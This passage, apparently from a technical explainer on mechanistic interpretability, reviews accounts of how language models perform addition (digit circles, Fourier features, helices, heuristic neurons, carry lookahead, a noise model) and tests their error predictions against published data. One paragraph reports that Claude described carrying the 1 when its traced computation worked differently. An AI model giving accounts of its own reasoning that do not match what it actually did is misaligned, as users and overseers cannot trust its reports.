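The small networks trained on addition process one digit at a time, but many language models process whole numbers. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has a single token for every number up to 361, and Meta's Llama 3 has one for every number up to 999. Given "36+59=", these models have to produce 95 in one step, from tokens that don't show the digits separately. Since 2024, researchers have proposed five main accounts of how language models do this. Each implies a typical error, so a model's mistakes should help identify the right account.

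### Errors in a single digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began with the errors language models make in addition. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and language models are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. The researchers tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one. A model that stored numbers as points on a line should instead make many small errors, because noise would move the answer slightly up or down. Levy and Geva therefore proposed that the model stores each digit separately.

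To test this, they trained probes to read a digit d as a point on a circle:

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi d}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi d}{10}\right)$$

The probes recovered every base-10 digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Accuracy was much lower in every other base, typically no more than 20%. The result is less surprising in Mistral than in Llama because Mistral has a separate token for each digit.

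Moving a digit to the opposite side of its circle should change it by 5, so flipping the middle digit of 375 should give 325. Levy and Geva tested this on x + 0 for every x from 0 to 999. Llama gave exactly the predicted number in 10–15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A random replacement would be right 0.1% of the time. The circles clearly affect the answer, but the low rate of exact matches suggests that the model also stores the number in other ways.

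The single-digit errors prompted the account, so they don't count as a successful prediction of it. The probes and the flipped digits are independent evidence that the model represents individual digits, but neither shows which sums it will get wrong.

### Rough size and remainders

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, proposed that models compute the rough size of an answer separately from its remainders. They further trained the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it got 99.74% of the test sums right. They converted each layer's output into logits, which are scores for each possible answer. For 15 + 93, some layers gave high scores to numbers close to 108, while others gave high scores to all even numbers or to every number with the right remainder after division by 10.

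A Fourier transform of the logits separates the two. Slow waves give the rough size, and fast waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, give the remainders. In simplified form, if s is the right answer, the logit of a candidate c is

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx g(c-s) + \sum_{T \in \{2,5,10\}} \alpha_T \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi(c-s)}{T}\right)$$

where g is a broad hump that peaks at zero and α_T is the strength of each wave. All the cosines peak at the right answer, and they all peak again 10 away from it. Only g can distinguish 108 from 98 or 118, but g barely distinguishes 108 from 107, which the cosines do easily. Damage to the slow waves should therefore cause errors in multiples of 10, and damage to the fast waves should cause near misses.

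Zhou and colleagues removed each kind of wave from the outputs of the MLP layers, the attention layers or both, and measured the accuracy:

| Waves removed | From MLP layers | From attention layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

The errors matched the account. Removing low-frequency components from the MLP layers produced answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100, while removing high-frequency components from the attention layers produced answers that were off by less than 6.

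The researchers also trained the same architecture on sums alone, starting from random weights. This network developed no fast waves and reached only 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The comparison is useful because the network made the errors the account implies without the researchers removing anything by hand. The waves seem to come from pretraining on text. GPT-2 small got 54% of the test sums right when it learned addition from scratch, and all of them right when it started with number vectors from a pretrained model.

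In models that had not been fine-tuned on addition, most errors were multiples of 10. The share was 93% for GPT-J, 73% for Microsoft's Phi-2, 87% for Google's PaLM-2, and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the closed models also use Fourier features. This is weak evidence, because such an error means only that the last digit was right, and Levy and Geva's account also implies many such errors.

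### Adding on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They found that these models represent a number a approximately as

$$h_a = C\left(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \ldots\right)^{T}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

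where C is a fitted matrix (the raised T just marks a column vector). With one period, this shape is a helix, like a coiled spring. The position along the spring gives the number's size, and the angle gives its remainder. With four periods, the number has a position on four circles at once.

To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, researchers patched the fitted helix into a prompt in place of the real activation for the first number. This raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms.

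Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, after the method for modular addition. However, they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, which is the addition itself.

The helix account implies a specific ranking of wrong answers. The table adds up the four cosines for candidates at different distances from the right answer, assuming that all four circles count equally:

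| Distance from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of cosines | 4.00 | 1.12 | 1.49 | −1.14 | −0.05 | 3.81 | 3.31 |

The numbers 10 away from the correct answer are by far its closest competitors, so a little noise should produce errors of exactly 10. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time.

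Dropping a carry would also make an answer 10 too low. If this were the usual cause, the last digits of the two numbers should nearly always add up to 10 or more when GPT-J's answer is 10 too low. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such sums were not significantly more common among those errors than among others. Dropped carries therefore can't explain most of these errors, though they may cause an occasional one.

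"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" concludes that GPT-J's errors arise when it turns the helix into an answer. GPT-J's final logits mostly repeat with a period of 10, which explains errors in both directions. The logits also tend to fall as numbers get larger, which may explain why answers that are too low are more common. The researchers developed this explanation after seeing the errors, so it wasn't a prediction. It implies more trouble with larger numbers but doesn't otherwise identify which sums GPT-J will get wrong.

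They also tested whether GPT-J could add using only the straight-line part of its number vectors. A line fitted these vectors almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but for sums below 100, adding along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Even a very good linear representation is too imprecise for exact addition, which may be why the models also use circles.

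### Many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two sizes of Llama 3, and concluded that the models don't use a single algorithm for arithmetic. They looked at individual MLP neurons in the middle and late layers. One neuron in Llama 3 8B fires on subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, such as whether the first number is even, or to another pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68, several neurons each add a little to the logit of 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination a *bag of heuristics*.

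About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to explain most of Llama's performance on arithmetic. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule, then removed the neurons for one type at a time. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, more than on problems where it didn't.

If correct answers depend on many rules adding up, you would expect failures on problems where few rules apply. Nikankin and colleagues tested this on 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right and 50 that it got wrong, and found instead that more heuristic neurons applied to the problems it got wrong. They also found that the neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support on those problems, as expected.

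The second result doesn't help much with prediction. Whenever the model failed, a wrong number had a higher logit than the right answer, so weak support for the right answer is unsurprising. Predicting the actual mistake would require adding up the neurons' effects on every candidate answer, and Nikankin and colleagues measured only their effect on the right one.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

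*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes a single sum. The researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers. Its features are usually inactive and often easier to interpret than neurons. They used the substitute to map which features influence which others on a given prompt, then tested the map by changing features in the original model.

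For 36 + 59, the map shows two main paths:

1. *Rough size.* Features for numbers close to 36 and close to 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
2. *Last digit.* Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates one for sums ending in 5.

Later features combine the two results to give 95. In the simplest version of this account, the output is the number with the right last digit that is closest to the rough estimate. The estimate here is 92, which is closer to 95 than to 85. An estimate within 5 of the true sum therefore gives the right answer, and a worse one gives an answer that is off by 10. A failure in the last-digit path instead gives an answer that is slightly off. Zhou and colleagues produced the same two kinds of error by removing waves.

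This method has no separate carrying step because the rough estimate already includes the carry. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1, so its explanation would be a poor basis for predicting its errors.

The feature for the pair of endings works like an entry in a memorized addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such intermediate features. A feature fires when a weighted sum of its inputs is above a threshold. If f(x, y) is that sum for the problem x + y, measured from the threshold, and x and y contribute separately, then

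$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" adds a contribution from each number and fires when the total is positive. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together equal its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs contain the same first numbers and the same second numbers. If the feature fires on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must therefore also fire on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, where the sum isn't 5. So the model can't compute a general feature for the sum from the two separate numbers in one step.

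The researchers tested the two paths by suppressing features, setting each to the negative of its normal value. Suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the same tens digit and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Both wrong answers were close to 95, as the account implies, but only 98 had the expected last digit. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these exact numbers.

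Suppressing the features for rough size didn't change the last-digit path, so the two paths seem separate. But all these tests alter the model's computation of a single sum by hand, so they don't show which sums the unaltered model gets wrong.

### The same features outside explicit sums

Lindsey and colleagues also looked for other text that activates the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. It fired in many places with no plus sign, often where there was a reason for the next number to end in 5:

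- In a table of astronomical measurements, each period lasts 38 or 39 minutes. One starts at minute 6, and the model predicts that it will end at minute 45.
- In a business table, costs rise by about $9,000 a row. After $26,880 comes $35,820, so the thousands go from 26 to 35.
- In a list of citations, the journal *Polymer* appears with volume number 36. The year before its first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 gives 1995, the year of publication.

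The researchers found these examples by looking at text where the feature was active and then working out why. They don't report how often the feature's activity has such an explanation, so the examples don't show how reliably it predicts a 5.

The researchers tested the citation more directly. If the model calculates the year by adding, replacing the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 should change the last digit from 5 to 8. The model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. Someone who thought Claude had memorized publication dates would have had no reason to expect 1998. But the researchers chose the feature by hand, and they leave open how the model recognizes that a citation requires addition. So, as with GPT-2 small's circuit for later years, we can't predict from how the mechanism works when the model will use it.

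The model's answer also depends on how it uses the sum. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model toward answering 9. Other features detect that another step remains, and the model correctly answers 27. If those other features failed, we would expect the model to answer 9.

### Adding six months to August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B adds six months to August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It uses the same method for weekdays and hours. Although language models represent the months on a circle, Llama doesn't find the answer by moving halfway around it, which would be similar to how small networks that learned modular addition work.

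They showed this by patching between the two kinds of problem. Patching the result of "6+8=" into a question about months often made the model answer "February". Patching the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum often made it answer 14. A model that only moved around a circle of months could not distinguish 14 from 2.

Sometimes the patched model answered 114 instead. Feucht and colleagues suggest that it never needs to represent hundreds when working with months. The circles explain the extra 100, because 14 and 114 are at the same position on every circle whose period divides 100.

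The two accounts also imply different mistakes. On a circle of months, going past December should be no harder than any other move, but a model that adds first has to convert any sum above 12 back to a month. On questions that added up to 12 months, Llama was right 82% of the time, and most of its errors came when the answer went past December. Feucht and colleagues then took questions about months that the model had answered wrongly and patched their results into ordinary sums. In 63% of these tests, the model gave the right sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October, which means the addition had often worked and the mistake came afterwards.

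### One computation or several?

*Arithmetic in the Wild* also suggests that two of the accounts describe the same computation at different levels, at least for some neurons. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, that Llama uses for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. These neurons fall into groups, and each group computes the sum's position on the circle for one period. A neuron that responds to a particular remainder looks like one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, but its output is also a position on a circle, as Zhou and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark describe.

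Much of this work was done at Goodfire, whose summary of it, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, calls the account incomplete because the researchers had to make the circles many times larger than normal to control the answer.

Ameisen and colleagues similarly describe Claude's features as high- and low-precision versions of the clock method, but they found important features that waves don't describe well, such as one for sums that start with 95. The Fourier account is specific only if it needs few waves, because enough waves can reproduce any pattern. In GPT-J, replacing the most important neurons' inputs with fitted waves kept about 75% of the performance. The helix for the sum worked less well in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may also use other methods. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*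 (2026) notes that heuristics and exact computation can coexist in one model.

The accounts also disagree about which layers compute remainders, and this is harder to reconcile. Zhou and colleagues found that attention layers do most of this computation in GPT-2-XL, while research on GPT-J and Llama attributes it to MLP layers. This may be a real difference between the models, or it may result from training GPT-2-XL further on sums. Using an account of one model to predict the effect of removing attention layers from another could therefore easily give the wrong answer.

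Levy and Geva's circles also differ slightly from Kantamneni and Tegmark's. Both accounts use a circle with period 10 for the last digit. For the tens digit, Levy and Geva's circle puts 30 and 39 at the same point, while Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle with period 100 spaces them out. Errors near a multiple of 100 could distinguish the accounts. If the right answer is 203, an error of 10 on the helix gives 193 or 213, while moving one step around a separate circle for the tens digit gives 213 or 293. Most errors of 10 change only one digit under either account, so Levy and Geva's 80% figure doesn't show which is correct.

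Multiplication may provide another test. If a model stores whether a number is odd or even separately from its other remainders, it could get the last digit wrong by 2 or 4 and still get odd or even right. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested several small models on 16,991 multiplication problems. When small Qwen models got a digit wrong toward the right-hand end of the answer, the digit was usually still correctly odd or even. This fits a model that represents odd and even on a separate circle. For the last digit, though, a model could get the same result from the much simpler rule that a product is odd only when both numbers are odd.

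## Carry errors in language models: predicted and measured error rates

Like Quirke and Barez's small networks, some language models write a sum one digit at a time from the left. To get the first digit of 147 + 255 right, such a model has to determine in advance whether a carry from the units will pass through the tens. The small one-layer network failed on long cascades of carries because it didn't use digits far enough to the right. Baeumel and colleagues propose that pretrained language models use only the next column to anticipate a carry, and they predict from this how often the first digit will be wrong.

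The idea came from probes that Baeumel and colleagues trained to read the digits of a three-digit sum. They trained one probe per digit because Levy and Geva had found that language models represent each digit of a number separately. They applied the probes to Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B just before the models wrote the hundreds digit. The hundreds digit was easy to read from the activations, and the tens digit was harder. Accuracy for the units digit stayed below 24% in every layer, compared with 10% for guessing.

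### The one-column rule

Suppose a model is adding k numbers. Let t be the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, and let c_max = ⌊9k/10⌋ be the largest carry that column can receive (the brackets mean rounding down). The rule compares two possible carries:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad \text{and} \quad \left\lfloor \frac{t + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

If the two possible carry values agree, the model uses that value, and otherwise it picks one of them at random. When adding two numbers, c_max is 1, so the values differ only when t is 9.

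For 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 13, or 14 with the carry from the ones digits. Both 13/10 and 14/10 round down to 1, so the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which matches the correct answer, 440.

In 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, so the carry into the hundreds place could be 0 or 1, depending on the ones digits. The model therefore writes 3 or 4 as the hundreds digit with equal probability. The correct answer is 402, so the model should be wrong half the time.

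### Checking the predicted accuracy

Two digits can have 19 different sums, from 0 to 18, and only 9 is ambiguous. Baeumel and colleagues therefore predict a first-digit accuracy of (18 + 0.5)/19 = 97.4%. They tested each model on 5,000 addition problems, with and without a worked example in the prompt. Gemma got 97.12% of first digits right without the example and 98.04% with it, and Mistral got 94.60% and 97.46%. They write that the prediction matches these figures "almost exactly".

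But the calculation wrongly treats all 19 sums as equally likely. Two random digits sum to 9 with probability 0.1, not 1/19, so the rule predicts an accuracy of 0.9 + 0.05 = 95%.

The same problem affects the prediction for four numbers. Nine of the 37 possible column sums are ambiguous (7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 and 29), which gives the published figure of 87.8%. With random digits, these sums come up 30% of the time, so the rule predicts 85%. In general, the last digit of a column sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and k − 1 of those ten digits are ambiguous. For up to ten numbers, the corrected prediction is therefore

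$$1 - \frac{k-1}{20}$$

The table compares both predictions with the accuracy the models reached after one worked example.

| Numbers added | Published prediction | Corrected prediction | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 98.0% | 97.5% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 96.5% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 90.7% | 81.4% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80% | 83.9% | 70.8% |

For two numbers, the correction nearly doubles the predicted error rate, from 2.6% to 5%. Mistral's error rate without a worked example still fits the prediction, but Gemma makes only about half as many errors as the rule implies. Gemma's earlier close match was therefore due to the weighting.

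Baeumel and colleagues tested sums of up to 11 numbers, and accuracy fell as numbers were added, as the rule predicts. This is weak evidence, since almost any account implies that longer sums are harder. The rule also fit poorly for sums of many numbers when the prompt had no worked example. For eight numbers, the published prediction is 66.4% accuracy, but Mistral got 43.6% and Gemma 15.8%. The researchers suspect that the models had seen few such sums in training.

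A later version of the paper keeps the equal weighting but describes the rule as an upper bound on accuracy. Baeumel and colleagues also tested newer Gemma models for this version, and Gemma-2-9B exceeded the supposed bound for two numbers, with accuracies of 98.8% and 99.2%.

The rule isn't an upper bound even in theory, because a model with one column of lookahead can do better than choosing at random between two possible carries. Suppose four tens digits sum to 27. The units would have to send a carry of 3 to bring this to 30, and four random digits sum to 30 or more only about 2% of the time, so the model should pick a carry of 2. If it picked the likelier carry for every ambiguous sum, it would get the hundreds digit right about 95% of the time with four numbers, barely less than with two. One-column lookahead would therefore explain Mistral's fall to 81.4% only if the model also often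 picked the less likely carry.

### Five kinds of carry

Baeumel and colleagues also built five sets of 100 sums, each with a different carry pattern. These are the first-digit accuracies, without a worked example:

| Pattern | Example | What the rule implies | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens don't sum to 9 | 231 + 124 | correct | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | correct | 100% | 99% |
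| Carry from the units passes through a 9 | 246 + 155 | coin flip | 77% | 81% |
| Tens produce a carry themselves | 252 + 163 | correct | 100% | 99% |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | coin flip | 71% | 86% |

This is much better evidence than the overall accuracy because it doesn't depend on how common each column sum is, and the rule correctly identified the two difficult sets. Someone who thought only that carries are hard would have expected mistakes on 252 + 163 and none on 256 + 142, which has no carry.

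Still, both models did much better than chance on the difficult sets, which is a serious problem for the rule. A model whose only information is that the tens digits sum to 9 can't distinguish 246 + 155 from 256 + 142. If it adds a carry 77% of the time on sums like the first, it must also do so on sums like the second, where it would be right only 23% of the time. However often it adds a carry, the two accuracies should add up to 100%. Mistral's add up to 148% and Gemma's to 167%, so both models must have some information about the units digits.

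The difficult sets explain only about half of the first-digit errors that each model made in the larger test without a worked example, given how often tens digits sum to 9. Sets of 100 sums are too small to show where the other errors come from.

The rule predicts the remaining digits less well. If a model misses the carry into the hundreds in 246 + 155, the rule implies 301, because the tens column still receives a carry from the units. The later version reports that models tend to write 391, which is closer to the correct 401. Similarly, a model that wrongly starts the answer to 256 + 142 with a 4 tends to write 400, not 498. The later digits seem to depend on the first mistake, which suggests that the model also computes the answer's approximate size.

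The later version adds an intervention on Gemma-2-9B. The researchers took neurons associated with the tens digit and replaced their activations during 347 + 231, which has no carry, with those from 347 + 482, where the tens digits produce a carry. The probability that the answer started with 5 fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability that it started with 6 rose by 48.8. These neurons clearly affect the carry into the hundreds. The experiment tests the claim that models look at the next column, which was already well supported, but it doesn't test the claim that they look no further.

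### A limit between tokens

Llama 3 8B writes a three-digit answer as a single token, and it got at least 99% of the answers right in all five sets. To test whether it has the same limit when an answer takes more than one token, Baeumel and colleagues gave it sums of six-digit numbers, which it answers in two three-digit tokens. For 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, it has to write "223" first. The thousands digit depends on the tens column, two places away, because the hundreds digits sum to 9 and the tens produce a carry.

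As predicted, Llama's accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply when the carry started in the tens, but not in the same way when it started in the hundreds. The 70-billion-parameter version showed a similar pattern, with 79% accuracy when there were no carries, 67% with a carry from the hundreds and 48% with one from the tens. But it also made many mistakes on sums without any carry, so a short lookahead can explain only some of its errors.

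### A carry estimate with noise

The models' partial knowledge of the units makes more sense if they estimate the carry from all the columns to the right, but imprecisely. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose an account of this kind. If r₁ is the digit sum of the next column to the right, r₂ that of the one after it, and so on, they define the *carry potential* as

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \cdots$$

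Rounding Φ down gives the correct carry. For the hundreds digit, Φ is 1.3 + 0.10 = 1.40 in 147 + 293 and 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02 in 147 + 255. Both round down to 1, but 1.02 is very close to the threshold.

Wen and colleagues suppose that the model works with Φ plus random noise, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The model makes an error when the noise moves the estimate past a whole number. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the probability of an error is

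$$P(\text{error}) = Q\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. With σ = 0.05, this gives about a 34% chance of error for 147 + 255 and almost none for 147 + 293. Between any two whole numbers, the error rate should follow a U-shaped curve, high at both ends and low in the middle.

The test used 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and Qwen3-4B, a small open model that writes one digit per token. Each answer was cut off at its first wrong digit so that earlier mistakes couldn't cause later ones. Errors were most common when Φ was near 1 or 2 and least common when it was near 1.5. The best-fitting curve had a σ of about 0.05 and explained 80% of the variation in the error rate (R² = 0.80). For Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, R² was about 0.7.

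The account predicts the shape of the curve but not its height, because the researchers fitted σ to the errors. They had to refit it for longer sums, and it rose to 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five. The account doesn't give a value for six, so it can't yet predict a new error rate. The curve also covers only answers that are off by one, though these made up 93% of the errors at the digit position the researchers studied most closely. The first and last digits of an answer follow different patterns.

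The noise account does explain why Mistral and Gemma did better than chance. When two tens digits sum to 9, Φ can be anywhere from 0.90 to 1.08, and only some of these values are very close to 1. With σ = 0.05, the value from Qwen3-4B, the formula gives an accuracy of about 69% on sums like 246 + 155 and 76% on sums like 256 + 142. The measured accuracies were between 71% and 86%. This check is rough because the noise level comes from a different model and a harder task, but the predictions are closer to the measured accuracies than the 50% that the one-column rule implies.

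The two accounts also disagree about sums that nobody has singled out for testing. The one-column rule predicts no trouble when the tens digits sum to 10, but the noise account predicts a risk of error if the units digits are small. In 151 + 251, for example, Φ is 1.02, the same as in 147 + 255. Comparing error rates on such pairs would be a good way to choose between the two accounts.

Wen and colleagues also tested the account by pushing individual last-layer activations along the direction from the average state with a carry of 1 to the average state with a carry of 2. A wrong answer at Φ = 1.96 changed to the right digit after a push of about 0.1, while a correct answer at Φ = 2.36 changed only after a push of about 0.5. We would expect this if distance from the threshold matters, but the published thresholds come from only four examples.

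### Detecting errors with probes

If noise corrupts only the last step, the model should often still have the information needed for the right answer when it gets a sum wrong. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested this in Gemma 2 2B in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They trained two probes on the activations at the equals sign of three-digit sums, one to predict the first digit the model would write and the other to predict the correct first digit. In the late layers, both probes were right more than 90% of the time on a dataset in which half the model's answers were wrong.

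A probe might find the correct answer by reading the two input numbers and adding them itself. To check, Sun and colleagues trained probes on an early layer, and these probes could read the input digits with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes for the correct answer didn't work well until much later layers, so they seem to rely on something the model has computed. Sun and colleagues think the model has computed partial, noisy information about the answer.

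When the two probes disagree, the model is probably about to make a mistake. Detectors based on this disagreement, and a single probe trained directly to detect errors, mostly exceeded 90% accuracy. Without further training, they were also right about 85% of the time on word problems that the model solved in written steps.

These accuracies apply when about half the answers are wrong. Suppose instead that a model gets 3% of its sums wrong and a detector is right 90% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers. In 1,000 sums, the detector would catch 27 of the 30 errors but also flag 97 correct answers.

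A detector also differs from a mechanism in when it can predict errors. It needs the activations from a sum, so someone has to run the model on that sum first. The one-column rule can identify risky sums in advance from their digits alone.

Sun and colleagues used their detector to find suspicious steps in word problems, then asked the model to redo them. The best prompts corrected 11.8% of the 178 errors that the detector caught and left all 22 wrongly flagged answers unchanged. Wen and colleagues tried the same approach on Qwen3-4B, where it corrected only 0.08% of errors.

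The paper's own method checks each digit the model produces using two probes of its activations. One probe reads the last digit of the current column's sum, and the other estimates Φ. The method keeps the model's digit if it fits the column sum and some carry within 0.1 of the estimate. Otherwise, it writes the digit that the two probes imply. This raised per-digit accuracy from 86.26% to 89.56%, correcting 30% of the wrong digits and preserving 98% of the right ones.

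The improvement is only weak evidence for the noise account, because a simpler method did nearly as well. Replacing every digit with a probe's best guess at the correct one gave 89.13% accuracy. A more informative experiment supplied the true value of either the carry or the column sum and used a probe to estimate the other. Accuracy was 96.0% with the true carry but only 90.5% with the true column sum, so the carry is the less reliable of the two readings, as the noise account implies.

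### Errors in larger commercial models

In February 2026, Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google published *AI-rithmetic*, a survey of addition errors in much larger models. They gave each model 10,000 sums of two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, and asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of error accounted for most of the wrong answers.

A *close-carry error* occurs next to a column that barely produces a carry or barely fails to. Either the first wrong digit is one too high and the column to its right sums to 9, or the digit is one too low and that column sums to 10. Both sums include any carry into that column. A digit that was off by one for an unrelated reason would meet this definition only about one time in ten.

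A *misalignment error* occurs when the model adds the numbers as if the digits of one had shifted left or right. For example, an answer to 555,555 + 123,456 that starts with 567900 counts as a misalignment error, because 5,555,550 + 123,456 is 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues required at least the first six digits to match the misaligned sum, which would rarely happen by chance.

| Model | Share of errors that fit either kind | More common kind |
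|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | close carry |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | misalignment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | misalignment |

The noise account predicts the close-carry errors. When a model adds two numbers, Φ is between 0.9 and 1 if a column sums to 9, including the incoming carry, and between 1 and 1.1 if it sums to 10. Close-carry errors are therefore the carry errors that occur within 0.1 of the threshold. With σ = 0.05, nearly all carry errors should fall in this range.

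The one-column rule also implies close-carry errors, but only in columns where the two digits sum to 9. These make up about half of the columns that Bie and colleagues count as close. In the others, the digits sum to 8 with an incoming carry or to 10 without one. The published categories combine all these cases, so the errors would have to be sorted by digit sum to show whether they also occur in these other columns.

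Neither carry account explains the misalignment errors, which seem to depend partly on how models divide numbers into tokens. GPT-5 splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, so the last group is shorter unless the number's length is a multiple of three. It was noticeably more accurate when every group had three digits. Claude Opus 4.1 appears to use similar groups, and when it misaligned two numbers, the most common shift was three places. But models that read one digit at a time tended to make more misalignment errors overall, so uneven groups can't be the main cause.

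Bie and colleagues also tested whether close-carry errors happen independently. If each close carry independently goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n of them should avoid such errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. They took sums with exactly 15 close carries, chose p to match each model's error rate, and compared the predicted and actual positions of the first error. These matched well for Gemma 3 27B but less closely for several other models, which made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry.

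Bie and colleagues studied the models' behavior but not their activations, and several mechanisms could produce the same pattern of errors. Newer models have replaced Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these percentages may not apply to current models.

A model can also avoid carry errors by using another method. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually wrote a short Python program to add the numbers, and its accuracy was much higher. Its remaining errors came from not running the program or from copying the result incorrectly, neither of which depends on whether a column sums to 9.

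## From mechanism to guarantee: bounds that cover every input

Researchers tested the predictions about carries by running models on samples of sums, which left all the other sums unchecked. When there are few possible inputs, they can check every one. Running Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network on every pair proves exactly how accurate it is, and requires no knowledge of how it works. But the number of pairs grows quickly as the numbers get longer. There are 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, and checking them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 3,000 years.

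Knowing the mechanism can shorten the proof. If a network handles thousands of inputs in the same way, checking the hardest one may settle the rest. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this idea to prove statements of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\text{score}(x)\right] \ge b$$

Here D is a stated distribution of inputs, the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the guaranteed accuracy. A program computes b from the network's weights. A separate proof shows that, for any network with that architecture, b never exceeds the true accuracy.

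If the researchers have misinterpreted the network, b will be low but still correct. The bound also holds if a different circuit takes over on some inputs, because the proof takes all the weights into account and assumes that whatever the researchers can't explain does as much damage as possible.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and no MLP layer. On average they were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

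The researchers worked out the mechanism in one network and confirmed it in the others. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

A simplified example shows how this helps. Suppose the largest number is 50 and appears once. Suppose also that full attention to a number puts its logit 20 above all the others, and that everything else in the network can change the difference between two logits by at most 4. (The 20 is close to the measured average, but the 4 is invented.)

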